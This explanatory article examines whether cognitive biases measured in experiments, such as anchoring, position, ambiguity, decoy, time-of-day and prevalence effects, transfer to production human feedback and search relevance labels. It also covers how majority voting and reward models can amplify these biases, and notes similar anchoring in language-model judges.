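# How far cognitive biases measured in experiments carry over to human feedback labels for AI

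## What a bias rate measures and what it means for one to transfer

Companies that build AI models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models produce, and then train and test the models on those judgements. A human feedback label is the judgement a rater records about an item, such as that one answer is better than another, that a reply deserves four points out of five, or that a comment is abusive. The best-known use of these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes as the dominant way of fitting language models to human goals and values.

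In labelling, a cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something irrelevant to the question the rater is answering, such as which answer appeared first on the screen or how long an answer is. Psychologists have described more than 180 cognitive biases, according to *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Much of what researchers know about the size of these shifts comes from experiments. Production labels come from the ordinary running of a real system or labelling operation, where nobody arranged the conditions for measurement. How far the experimental results carry over to production labels matters because a developer who corrects for a bias that the labels don't have adds a new error to them.

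### From the rater's screen to the trained model

In the simplest labelling task, the rater picks a category, such as harmful or harmless. In a rating task, the rater gives a score, often from 1 to 5. In a comparison, the rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and says which is better, which produces a preference label. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie that some early projects used. The finer grades are often discarded before training. Anthropic's early work, for example, reduced the eight points to a win or loss. Ordinary users also produce labels when they press thumbs up or thumbs down, or when a chat product asks which of two answers they prefer.

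Developers who pay for labels often buy them from a data vendor. The two agree on guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. In his example of a smaller contract, worth about half a million dollars, delivery takes six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and he expects the developer to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

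Companies screen raters in very different ways. For the InstructGPT models of 2022, OpenAI's researchers tested how often applicants agreed with the researchers' own judgements and set a soft cut-off at 75%. Anthropic's researchers, whose work from the same year Coyne compares with OpenAI's, chose raters mainly for the sophistication of their dialogues. They did not filter on agreement, though they banned a few people whose work was very poor. Once labelling starts, companies can mix in gold questions, which have known answers, to check raters or give them feedback. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) names three main causes of bad data: unqualified raters, malicious raters, and raters who submit arbitrary labels to earn more.

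Some operations have several raters judge the same item. Aggregation then combines their answers into one label, by majority vote for instance, or keeps the share of raters who said yes. The labels go into a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The developer uses its scores to train the language model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the preference labels directly, which changes little about the bias problem.)

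### One comparison as a formula

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which its namesakes published in 1952 and which *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) traces back to Zermelo in 1929. It gives each answer a number $r$ for how good it is, and turns the gap between two answers into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

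If A and B have the same score, A wins half the time. A wins about 60% of the time if its score is 0.4 higher than B's, and about 73% if it is 1 higher. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every $r$ doesn't change these probabilities. To train a reward model, the developer adjusts its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no place yet for anything irrelevant. It takes one more term to make room:

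$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta(r_A - r_B) + b(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the irrelevant feature, say 1 for the answer on the left of the screen and 0 for the other, and $b$ is how strongly it pulls. The factor $\beta$ says how closely choices follow quality. (From one set of labels nobody can separate $\beta$ from the scale of $r$; it becomes useful when one compares groups of raters or conditions.)

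Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a model of this kind to votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. After they adjusted for which models wrote the answers and for other measured features of presentation, each extra standard deviation of length went with 8.3% higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even contest, the longer answer would win about 52% of the time instead of 50%. They decline to call this a bias, because a longer answer may also be more complete.

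Their caution points to a limit of the method. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) separates features that stay with an object through all its comparisons from features that change from one comparison to the next, such as position in a list of search results. Position is easy to test because showing the same pair in both orders flips $x$ and leaves $r$ unchanged. Length stays with the answer in either order, so swapping the order can't isolate its effect. If the longer answer wins, either its $r$ is higher or $b$ is positive, and the votes alone don't show which.

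### Error, disagreement, taste

With the second formula in hand, it is easier to keep apart several things that all look like "bad labels" from a distance.

Random error is a low $\beta$. When a rater is tired or clicks the wrong button, the choice becomes closer to a coin flip, and these errors average out over more labels. Bias is a nonzero $b$. More labels only make the estimate of it more precise, because additional raters lean the same way. If raters' values differ, there is no single $r$. One rater may want information from a helpful answer while another wants comfort, so they score answers differently, and the average may describe neither of them. Legitimate taste is the case where $x$ is relevant, so if short answers serve people better, brevity belongs in $r$.

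A rater may also have no view on which response is better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts labels into genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot, artefacts of the measurement, and "non-attitudes", which are answers that people give because the task demands one. In the formula, a non-attitude has no quality gap, so only $b(x_A - x_B)$ remains and even a weak irrelevant feature can tip the choice. One would therefore expect bias to be most visible on items that raters care little about.

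Ghafouri and colleagues report a case where inconsistent answers seem not to average out over a large dataset, contrary to the usual assumption. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 0–100 scale, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, and dropping the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be because raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. The dropped raters may also hold milder views, in which case the filter would remove differing values. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. The result is still evidence against the assumption that inconsistency is symmetric noise.

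### What the label should stand for

Whether a shift in $x$ is a bias or a taste depends on the purpose of the label, which differs across Coyne's three models of the rater's role. On the extension model, raters stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would, so the designers may overrule them freely. On the evidence model, raters tell the designers something the designers could not decide for themselves, either a fact, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, or the views of a community, such as what people find offensive. On the authority model, raters act as a small representative legislature, and their choice is binding because of who they are.

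Suppose raters like cheerful answers and the designers want a neutral tone. On the extension model, the raters' preference is an error, and gold questions should penalise it. If the labels are meant to report what the public likes, the preference is part of what they should record, and correcting the raters would make the data less accurate. On the authority model, the raters' preference decides which tone is better. But if the question is about a dosage, and cheerfulness makes a wrong figure look right, the preference is a bias again. An effect of an answer's position on the screen is a bias under all three models, because no sensible standard favours an answer for being on the left. This is one reason why position makes a good test.

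Production guidelines often don't make the purpose of the labels clear. Coyne points out that OpenAI's 2022 instructions told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own understanding of the words. Raters will have interpreted this in different ways. So even with the guidelines, a researcher who finds from production labels that raters preferred long answers may be unable to tell whether the company would consider that a mistake.

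### The bias rate, and four ways for it to transfer

A bias rate is the difference in how often raters give a label between two conditions that differ only in an irrelevant feature. If raters say "relevant" 60% of the time without the feature and 45% with it, the bias rate is 15 percentage points. The bias is induced if researchers cause the shift on purpose by altering the task or the interface, as they have done with labels for search results, and observed if the shift appears in labels from an unaltered task. An observed bias is closer to what a company wants to know about, but its cause is harder to identify.

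Transfer is the degree to which a bias from an experiment appears in production labels. It has four levels, which can come apart:

1. Existence. Does the shift appear in production labels at all? A failure to find it means little if the trigger is rare or the sample small.
2. Direction. Does it push the same way? Raters who learn that long answers are often padded could come to mark them down.
3. Size. Is the bias rate about the same number of points?
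4. Consequence. Does it change the final label after aggregation, or the model that the developer trains on it?

A bias can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth because a later step cancels it. It can also shrink and still matter a good deal if it affects the close judgments that determine what the model learns.

### Why the rate may move

Lambert notes that professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular language models, while many experiments recruit whoever is available on a crowd platform. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* lists a judge's professional background, experience, attention and emotional state, along with time limits and presentation order, among the things that can affect a comparison. Incentives also differ, since someone in a one-off study risks little by being careless, whereas a production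 rater may lose the work if their answers stray too far from what the company expects. That could make raters more careful or teach them to guess what the company wants.

The materials may matter more than either. The same pull $b$ produces different bias rates on different items, because the curve $\sigma$ is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A pull that takes a 60% chance down to 45% takes a 95% chance down only to about 91%. An experiment on clear-cut items will therefore find a smaller bias rate than one on close calls, even with the same raters and the same pull. Consistent with this, Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems showing that people repeat their ratings more reliably for very good and very bad items than for those in between. Developers prefer to collect comparisons of answers from their current family of models. Two such answers can be nearly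 alike, which would raise bias rates in production.

A bias's effect on a dataset also depends on how often its trigger appears. An experimenter often puts the trigger on half the items to get a clean comparison, but in production it may appear on one item in fifty. The bias rate on affected items could be the same in both settings, while the effect on the whole production dataset is tiny. Raters may also notice a trigger that keeps recurring and adjust for it.

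The effect of quality control is the hardest of these to predict. Gold questions catch a bias only if they contain its trigger, and a rater who is badly biased on hard items will still pass a set of obvious ones. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers removes a bias only if the researchers don't share it. Gautam and Srinath doubt that qualification tests, demographic filters and incentives are enough to remove cognitive biases, and they put more weight on task design. Their paper is a short review with no new measurements, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

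### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, raters answer a yes-or-no question about each item. A trigger present on 10% of items lowers the chance of a "yes" on those items from 60% to 45%. Over the whole dataset, the share of "yes" labels falls by a tenth of that 15-point drop, or 1.5 percentage points, which a manager watching the monthly totals would probably attribute to chance.

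Now let five raters judge each item and take the majority. If each rater says "yes" with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority says "yes" with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

| | One rater | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" without the trigger | 60% | 68.3% |
| Chance of "yes" with the trigger | 45% | 40.7% |
| Shift on affected items | 15 points | 27.6 points |
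| Shift over all items | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |

The vote nearly doubles the bias on affected items, to about 28 points. Majority voting protects against errors that raters make separately, because four correct votes outweigh one mistake. Here all five raters see the same trigger and lean the same way, and the vote amplifies whichever answer each rater is more likely to choose. With more raters, the shift on these items would climb towards 100 points.

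Voting doesn't always enlarge the shift. It does here because 60% and 45% lie on opposite sides of one half. If the trigger lowered the chance from 90% to 75%, the majority would go from about 99% to about 90%, and voting would shrink the bias from 15 points to under 10. (When raters miss a rare category more than half the time, extra votes make even the unbiased part of the label worse.) The calculation also assumes that raters split 60 to 40 on every item. If they agree completely on each item, and the 60% means that six items in ten are a clear "yes", a vote changes nothing and the shift stays at 15 points.

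The effect of a labelling bias on the trained model also depends on where the bias comes from. Suppose a bias of the same size affects a comparison that A should win 60% of the time. If the bias comes from screen position and the company randomises the order, A wins about 73% of the time in the good position and 45% in the bad one. That averages to 59%, so the reward model still learns that A is better. If the bias comes from a feature of B itself, such as its length, A wins 45% of the time in either position, and the reward model learns that B is better.

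### Why production rates are hard to see

To estimate a bias rate in production labels, a researcher needs the individual votes, a record of who cast each one and what was on the screen, and ideally some items that the same rater judged twice. Companies publish very little of this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Nvidia's HelpSteer sets are the largest recent human preference datasets he names for released models. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from releasing the data. Outsiders also don't know what mix of human and AI feedback went into the newest models.

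Broader measures of disclosure support his view. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of about 41, down from 58 in 2024, with training data among the most opaque topics. The drop reflects both stricter indicators and less cooperation. According to Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to submit a report, against 74% the year before. The indicators closest to rater labels cover the main sources of human-generated data and raters' instructions, pay, location and protections, so a company could satisfy them all without releasing any individual votes.

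Researchers therefore use the few datasets that allow a check. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because the same rater had scored similar prompts more than once, and they note that more widely used RLHF datasets lack such repeats. Compar:IA is a partial exception to this scarcity. Its July 2026 release holds roughly 208,000 reactions from live use, covering at least 119 models, and Zilinskas and colleagues could reconstruct the text on voters' screens when they voted. But the voters are visitors to a public website who work without guidelines or gold questions. The study's statistical intervals also treat each vote as independent, so they can't account for one person voting many times.

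## Search relevance labels: four induced biases and Bing's production records

Search engines depended on raters long before chatbots did. A relevance label records how well a document answers a query, either as a yes or no or on a scale from bad to perfect. Search companies use these labels much as chatbot developers use preference labels, to compare versions of a system and to train the ranker, the model that orders results. Search is also one of the few areas with evidence from both experiments and production labels. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, induced biases in raters, and Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, looked for biases in labels that Microsoft had collected while running its search engine, Bing.

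### Eickhoff's four experiments

Eickhoff took documents from three collections: web pages, news articles and medical papers. From each, he drew 50 documents that experts at NIST, the US standards agency, had labeled relevant to a given topic and 50 they had labeled not relevant. In the baseline task, raters saw a description of the topic and the document's title and text, and judged the document relevant or not relevant. They matched the NIST label about 80% of the time. Each experiment changed one thing about this task.

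The ambiguity effect is a reluctance to choose something when information about it is missing. Eickhoff added three fields to the screen: the document's age, its length, and a random number called the "k-Index", which he never explained. None of them predicts relevance well. Length was the best of the three, with a correlation of 0.23 with the NIST label. Raters called 58% of documents relevant on the plain screen and 59% with the fields filled in. When the fields read "unknown", the share fell to 44%, a bias rate of 15 percentage points compared with filled-in fields. The drop occurred for both relevant and non-relevant documents.

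In a follow-up, Eickhoff hid each field at random with a set probability. "Relevant" votes became rarer until about 60% of the fields were missing, then levelled off and partly recovered. He thinks raters had learned to expect gaps. If so, production raters who see "unknown" every day should be less affected by missing fields than his were. But his raters still said "relevant" less often with every field missing than with none missing.

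To test anchoring, the pull of an early figure or guess on a later judgement, he split the task into two stages. Raters first saw only the topic and the three fields and had to guess whether the document was relevant. They then saw the title and text and could change their answer. Accuracy was 0.49 for the guess, about chance level, and 0.67 after the second stage. A control group that saw everything at once reached 0.81. Raters who got the text first and the useless fields second did as well as the control group, so the two-stage format did not explain the lower accuracy.

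The result would be the same 0.67 if raters had judged 56% of the documents afresh, just as well as the control group did, and kept their guess on the other 44%. Keeping the guess may be anchoring in the psychologist's sense, but raters may also have been saving time, since it is less work than reading a document.

In the bandwagon experiment, raters saw an invented count of how many of ten earlier raters had voted "relevant". The higher the count, the more often raters said "relevant", though counts between four and six had no clear effect. Eickhoff then showed raters the real earlier votes, and accuracy fell from 80% to 76% because later raters copied early mistakes.

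The decoy effect is a shift towards an option when a similar but worse one appears beside it. Raters ranked three documents: a relevant one (A), an irrelevant one (B), and either C, which resembled B but matched the topic less well, or D, which resembled neither A nor B. They ranked B first 12% of the time when the third document was D and 35% of the time when it was C. This 23-point shift is the largest change in votes among the four biases. But Eickhoff searched for a suitable C and dropped the cases where he found none, so we can't tell from his result how often such sets of documents appear in ordinary search results.

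### From biased labels to worse rankers

Eickhoff next ran the plain task and all four biased versions on 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, with three raters per pair, paying three US cents per label. He gives the total as 135,000 labels, but the figures he reports multiply to 67,500. He used the labels to rank search systems from past competitions and compared the order with the one that NIST's labels produce. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. He also trained rankers on the labels and scored them against NIST's labels. The ranker scores below are for LambdaMART, a standard method, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant documents near the top.

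| Labels | Accuracy | Correlation of system rankings | Ranker score: web / medical / news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task | 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.93 | 0.28 / 0.24 / 0.32 |
| Ambiguity | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.87 | 0.25 / 0.21 / 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.72 | 0.22 / 0.16 / 0.21 |
| Bandwagon | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.83 | 0.25 / 0.23 / 0.28 |
| Decoy | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.86 | 0.23 / 0.22 / 0.26 |
| NIST experts | – | – | 0.34 / 0.32 / 0.38 |

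Rankers trained on the anchored labels did worse than BM25, an old word-matching formula that needs no training and scored 0.24, 0.21 and 0.25 on the three collections. Eickhoff also pooled the four biased label sets by majority vote, but accuracy was only 0.69, so mixing labels with different biases didn't cancel the biases out.

The plain task also produced worse rankers than NIST's expert labels did. On web pages, switching from expert to plain crowd labels lowered the ranker's score by 0.06, and adding the anchoring lowered it by another 0.06, so ordinary crowd error did as much harm as the bias. Showing real earlier votes reduced accuracy by 4 points in the small experiment and 10 in the large one. The effect varied this much between two experiments by one researcher, using the same kind of rater and the same trick, so it is optimistic to expect a precise figure to hold at a company.

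### Anchoring, late nights and familiar sites at Bing

Thomas and colleagues drew on hundreds of millions of labels from hundreds of thousands of raters, but most of the effects below come from several hundred thousand scores for web pages. Raters graded each page as bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. These raters had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test. Microsoft audited their scores against those of other raters and specialist auditors. It paid the raters by the hour, so they gained little by rushing. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among raters with less training and more reason to hurry.

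The researchers looked for anchoring by comparing the first label in a working session with the labels that followed. When a rater's first label was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". After a first "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely to be "perfect". The same comparison gave increases of 7% for "good" and 5% for "excellent", but after a first "fair", a grade raters seldom used, later labels were less likely to be "fair". These are all relative changes, so if "perfect" made up 5% of labels, for example, a 47% increase would bring it to a little over 7%.

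A generous rater will label both the first document and later ones "perfect" without any anchoring. The safeguards that Thomas and colleagues describe don't rule this out, because they apply to the documents, which the system shuffled, and not to raters' habits. The decay in matching labels is better evidence of anchoring. The second label in a session was the most likely to match the first, the third was somewhat less likely, and after about the tenth, labels matched no more often than chance. A lasting habit would have kept the match rate high all session. The anchoring is therefore probably real but brief, and it affects only a small part of the data in a session of several hundred labels.

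The hour of the day had a larger effect. Average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it, with the lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and the highest in the morning and early afternoon, by the rater's local time. The pattern remained in a model that allowed for differences between raters, so stricter people working at night can't fully explain it. The documents rated at 3 a.m. might still differ from those rated at noon. An effect of this size matters for Bing because two versions of its search engine usually differ by at most a few points. If raters scored the old version at night and the new one in the early afternoon, the timing alone would make the new one look better. This can happen by accident when a company collects labels for a baseline first and for the new system later. The day of the week moved scores by about a point either way, and the pattern varied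 by country. American raters, for instance, were more generous at weekends, and Spanish raters were strict on Mondays.

The effect of fatigue is less clear. Scores rose by 1.09 points for each hour of a session, while raters became faster and varied their grades less. Thomas and colleagues interpret this as tired raters assuming that a page is adequate instead of checking it. They also suggest that the layout may have made good grades easier to click. Practice alone would explain the speed, but it explains the drift towards good grades less easily. At night, scores instead fell the longer people worked, so correcting for fatigue with a single number would make the night shift's labels worse.

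Scores also rose by half a point each time a rater saw another page from the same website, so a site's fifth appearance scored about 2 points higher than its first. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to mere exposure, the tendency to like what is familiar, and note that pages from one site appeared in roughly random order. But only sites that Bing returns often can reach high counts, and those sites may be better. The researchers don't mention adjusting for which site a page came from. The increase also can't continue at the same rate indefinitely, since a hundred appearances would add about 50 points.

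Their last pattern comes from over 300 million small tasks of many kinds. Raters worked on an average of 2.14 different types of task a day, and each additional type went with a 0.3% drop in accuracy on gold questions. Switching between types may distract people, but it is equally possible that raters try another task because they are doing badly or because the system has just blocked them from one. Thomas and colleagues make no causal claim.

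These findings don't show how the labels affected a trained ranker, but there is some evidence that such shifts affect Microsoft's own measurements. In April 2021, a daily quality score for one part of Bing dropped by almost 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, although it usually varied by only about 0.1 a day. As far as the team knew, the search algorithm had not changed. The drop coincided with the start of a major religious festival and came mainly from countries where many people observe it. The score returned to normal when Microsoft collected more labels. The team suspects that tired or hungry raters caused the drop but says it can't prove this.

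### Left-hand pages

Thomas and colleagues have two results on whether people prefer whatever is on the left, and the gap between them is tempting to read as the effect of experience. In the first, they showed 1,000 untrained novices two pages of search results that differed only in background colour. One was white and the other a neon green that made the text hard to read. With the green page on the left, 32% of novices said they preferred it. With it on the right, 21% did. In the second, experienced raters compared about 5,000 pairs of ordinary result pages, ten times each and with the sides balanced. A page gained about 2% from being on the left. (The researchers also describe the novices' 11-point gap as a relative gain of 51%. If the 2% is relative too, it amounts to about one percentage point.)

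The researchers attributed the difference to the raters, but the pages also differed. They did not test novices on the ordinary pages or experienced raters on the green one.

Under the choice formula from the first section, a fall from 32% to 21% corresponds roughly to a bias that would shift an evenly matched pair by 14 points, from 57% to 43%. Ordinary result pages are presumably closer in quality than a readable and an unreadable one, so equally biased raters should show a larger gap in the second test than in the first. The gap was much smaller, which favours the researchers' view. However, a fifth of the novices preferred the unreadable page even when it was on the right. Some of them must have clicked carelessly or misunderstood the question, and people who click the first thing they see will produce a left-side bias. It is unclear whether they would have been as careless with a normal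 pair of pages. The green-page test is an experiment, even though a search company ran it, so the relevant figure for production labels is 2%. That bias was barely statistically significant (p = 0.03), and showing each page equally often on both sides largely cancels it.

### How much the two studies overlap

| Bias | Eickhoff | Thomas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Relevant" votes fell from 59% to 44% | – |
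| Anchoring | Accuracy of 0.67 after a forced guess, 0.81 without | Labels leaned towards the session's first label, for about ten labels |
| Bandwagon | Accuracy fell from 80% to 76% | – |
| Decoy | Wrong document first in 35% of cases instead of 12% | – |
| Left side | – | About 2% for experienced raters |
| Time of day | – | −3.79 to +2.71 points |
| Time in session | – | +1.09 points per hour |
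| Repeated site | – | +0.5 points per appearance |

Anchoring is the only bias that appears in both columns, but the triggers differ. Eickhoff's raters had to make an initial judgement of a document before seeing its text. Bing's raters judged one document properly and then moved on to another, often for a different query. Their first label might reasonably help them settle what "good" means, whereas a guess based on a random number does not. Both studies found that an earlier judgement can influence a later one. But they measured different things in different units, so their results can't show how large anchoring is in production relative to the experiment.

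The three other experimental biases have no production estimate here. For the bandwagon effect this may matter little, because raters can't follow other people's votes if the labelling tool hides them. The ambiguity and decoy effects deserve a check in production, because missing fields are common in real data and a task that ranks three or more items can easily include a decoy.

Thomas and colleagues think Eickhoff's results must be extreme cases, because he manipulated the screens and the assignments. There is good reason to treat the results as rough upper bounds, since he chose strong triggers and put them where they would have the most effect. Few companies would ask raters to guess a document's relevance from a meaningless index. His raters also had no long training and earned three cents a label.

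The bounds are not firm, because Eickhoff's design was in some respects less prone to bias than real work. Half of his documents were relevant and half were not, and the same bias would shift more votes on closer calls. He also handed out tasks one at a time to keep earlier items from influencing later ones, whereas Bing's raters worked through long sessions, where the effects of time of day, fatigue and familiarity can add up.

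### Anchoring in opposite directions

A developer can be cautious about the size of a bias. It is harder to deal with a bias that changes direction, as anchoring in search labels has.

Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, controlled the quality of the first 20 documents each rater saw on a topic, then examined the ratings of the next 28. According to Thomas and colleagues' summary, raters who began with good documents scored the later ones lower than raters who began with poor documents. The difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. This contrast effect is called threshold priming because the early documents set the standard for judging later ones.

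Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, found mostly the reverse. Their setting was between a laboratory and production, with queries from Bing's training data and 220 professional raters from Bing's labelling platform. For each of 400 queries, they picked three documents at random. One group of raters judged only the third document, while two other groups each judged one of the other documents first. Raters who had called the earlier document "good" or "perfect" were more likely to give the next one the same label, but those who had called it "bad" were less likely to call the next one "bad".

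Differences in how strict raters are would explain part of the first pattern, because Shokouhi and colleagues sorted the cases by the earlier document's label, but not the second, because a strict rater should label both documents "bad". The final labels were majority votes of three raters, and the shifts still appeared in them.

In the same paper, Shokouhi and colleagues examined six weeks of Bing logs from ordinary searchers. Search companies often infer relevance from how long someone stays on a page. When people left the first result within 15 seconds of clicking it, they left the second as quickly 46% more often than if the two visits had been unrelated. A poor set of results would produce this pattern without any bias, so the researchers compared visits to the same pages for the same queries with and without an earlier click, and the times still differed. The researchers acknowledge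 that some people are just in a hurry and would leave both pages quickly anyway, so the logs support the idea that people's judgement of a page is pulled towards their judgement of the previous one, but don't prove it.

Shokouhi and colleagues argue that their result and Scholer's are compatible. Seeing twenty documents can change a rater's idea of what a good one is, so the next looks better or worse by comparison. A single document is too little to do that, but it may lead the rater to expect the next to be similar. Thomas and colleagues draw on psychological work on anchors that people generate themselves to suggest another possibility, that raters start from their first judgement and adjust for the differences they notice. If the differences are small or hard to see, raters adjust too little and the labels stay close together, whereas obvious differences could push the labels apart.

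Either account would fit Bing's records, where the topics were mixed and labels leaned weakly towards the first label. These studies tested neither account directly. The direction of the bias in a company's labels would depend on how it arranges the queue, and Scholer's contrast effect is most likely in long runs of similar documents on one topic. A developer who applied Scholer's correction to Bing's labels would push them further in the direction they already leaned.

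### The same test on language models

Companies increasingly use language models for this labelling, which makes it easy to repeat Scholer's design. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, gave four models batches of passages to score from 0 to 3. Each batch began with either highly relevant or irrelevant passages and ended with the same passages of middling quality. With four opening passages and four test passages, GPT-4o scored the test passages about 1.1 on average after a relevant opening and 1.7 after an irrelevant one. This shift was in the same direction as in Scholer's raters and about twice as large, although the openings were more extreme than a mix of real search results would be.

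The effect did not hold for every model and combination of passages, contrary to the paper's abstract. LLaMa2-70B, an open model from Meta, showed the effect in the shortest batches, no clear difference with eight test passages, and the reverse effect with eight opening and eight test passages, though the reversal was barely significant (p = 0.049). GPT-4o also showed the reverse effect in two of the three set-ups on a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation. So the direction of the effect is unstable in models too, and batch length seems to be part of the reason.

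A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tried to reduce the effect by telling models to adopt a personality. It tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3 in eight set-ups each. A highly agreeable persona reduced the priming in all eight set-ups for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. The researchers counted how often each persona helped but didn't measure whether the labels became more accurate. Sending the model one passage at a time would remove the trigger but cost more.

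Models can also anchor on scores they are shown. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a threshold-like response in which the presence of a score from an earlier evaluation shifts the model's judgement. The pattern is clearest in GPT-4.1 and partly repeats in a small Llama model. This setup is closer to Eickhoff's bandwagon experiment than to Scholer's, because the anchor comes from outside. The finding can't settle how human raters behave in production, but a company that replaces its raters with a model shouldn't assume that order and earlier scores no longer matter.

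### Small effects beside large differences between raters

At Bing, who did the rating mattered more than any of these effects. After allowing for time in the session, Thomas and colleagues found a 13-point gap between a rater stricter than three quarters of their colleagues and one more generous than three quarters. In the time-of-day model, the gap was 15 points. Individual raters ranged from 7 to 79 on the 100-point scale. Part of this variation may reflect the documents, because raters only judge pages in languages they read, and Bing may be better in some languages than in others. Even so, the effect of an hour of fatigue is about a twelfth of the 13-point gap, and the difference between the lowest and highest hours of the day is about half of it. Raters also vary by contradicting their own earlier labels.

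The smaller effects can still matter to a company. If raters' strictness follows a bell curve, a gap of 14 points between the quartiles corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. Suppose 100 randomly chosen raters score one version of a search engine and another 100 score the next. Differences between the raters will typically shift the comparison by about 1.5 points, and by less with more raters. If the same people score both versions, the shift nearly disappears. A time-of-day effect doesn't average out this way. If raters label one version at the worst hour and the other at the best, the comparison is off by 6.5 points no matter how many raters take part.

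Thomas and colleagues therefore propose remedies that are mostly about scheduling and balance. They advise companies to release the labelling jobs for all systems at the same time, have raters judge some documents again in a later batch, and show each system equally often on the left. They also suggest mixing queries within a session, limiting its length, and considering an adjustment for each rater's strictness. Most of these steps don't require knowing the exact bias rate, which helps because the rates transfer poorly.

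*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) addresses problems that depend on the task itself with 12 questions adapted from a checklist for business decisions. A person designing a labelling task asks, for example, whether raters can see other people's votes, whether they might profit from a particular answer, and whether an early item could become a reference point. Other questions cover salient but irrelevant details, raters' prior beliefs, their overconfidence, and their doubts about being paid. The checklist helps designers spot risks before they collect labels, but it doesn't estimate the size of those risks.

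Draws and colleagues tried it on a task in which raters judged the viewpoint of search results on debated subjects, such as whether zoos should exist. In a pilot with 109 raters, each rater's first label had a correlation of 0.31 with the average of their later ones. The researchers then dropped ambiguous search results and admitted only raters with a stronger record. In the second round, with 56 raters, the correlation fell to 0.04, and agreement between raters rose from 0.21 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

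The two changes appear to have removed the effect, but they came at the same time, so it isn't clear which one worked. With only 56 people, the result is also compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3. Production teams often can't leave out ambiguous items, because those may be the items they most need labelled.

The researchers also reviewed 27 papers published at a leading crowdsourcing conference between 2018 and 2020, and couldn't rule out anchoring in 81% of them. Eight of the papers discussed cognitive biases at all.

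## Rare positives: from student experiments to a medical labelling platform

Eickhoff gave his raters equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents. In many labelling operations, raters look for something much rarer, such as a fraudulent payment or a cancerous cell. Researchers call these items positives, and their share of all items the prevalence. Overlooking a positive is a miss, and flagging a negative is a false alarm. When positives are rare, people miss a larger share of them and usually raise fewer false alarms, a pattern called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed about four times as large a share of targets when 1% of searches contained one as when 50% did.

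### Two ways to miss a positive

Signal detection theory, the usual tool for studying the effect, assumes that a rater says "yes" when the evidence for a positive exceeds some threshold. It describes the rater with two numbers:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the share of positives that the rater catches, $F$ is the share of negatives that the rater wrongly flags, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. $d'$ measures how well the rater can tell positives from negatives, and $c$ measures how much evidence the rater needs before saying "yes". A hypothetical rater who misses 23% of positives and flags 23% of negatives has a $d'$ of about 1.5 and a $c$ of 0. If this rater becomes more reluctant to say "yes" but no worse at telling the two apart, misses might rise to 38% while false alarms fall to 12%. Low prevalence typically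 raises $c$ in this way and leaves $d'$ about the same.

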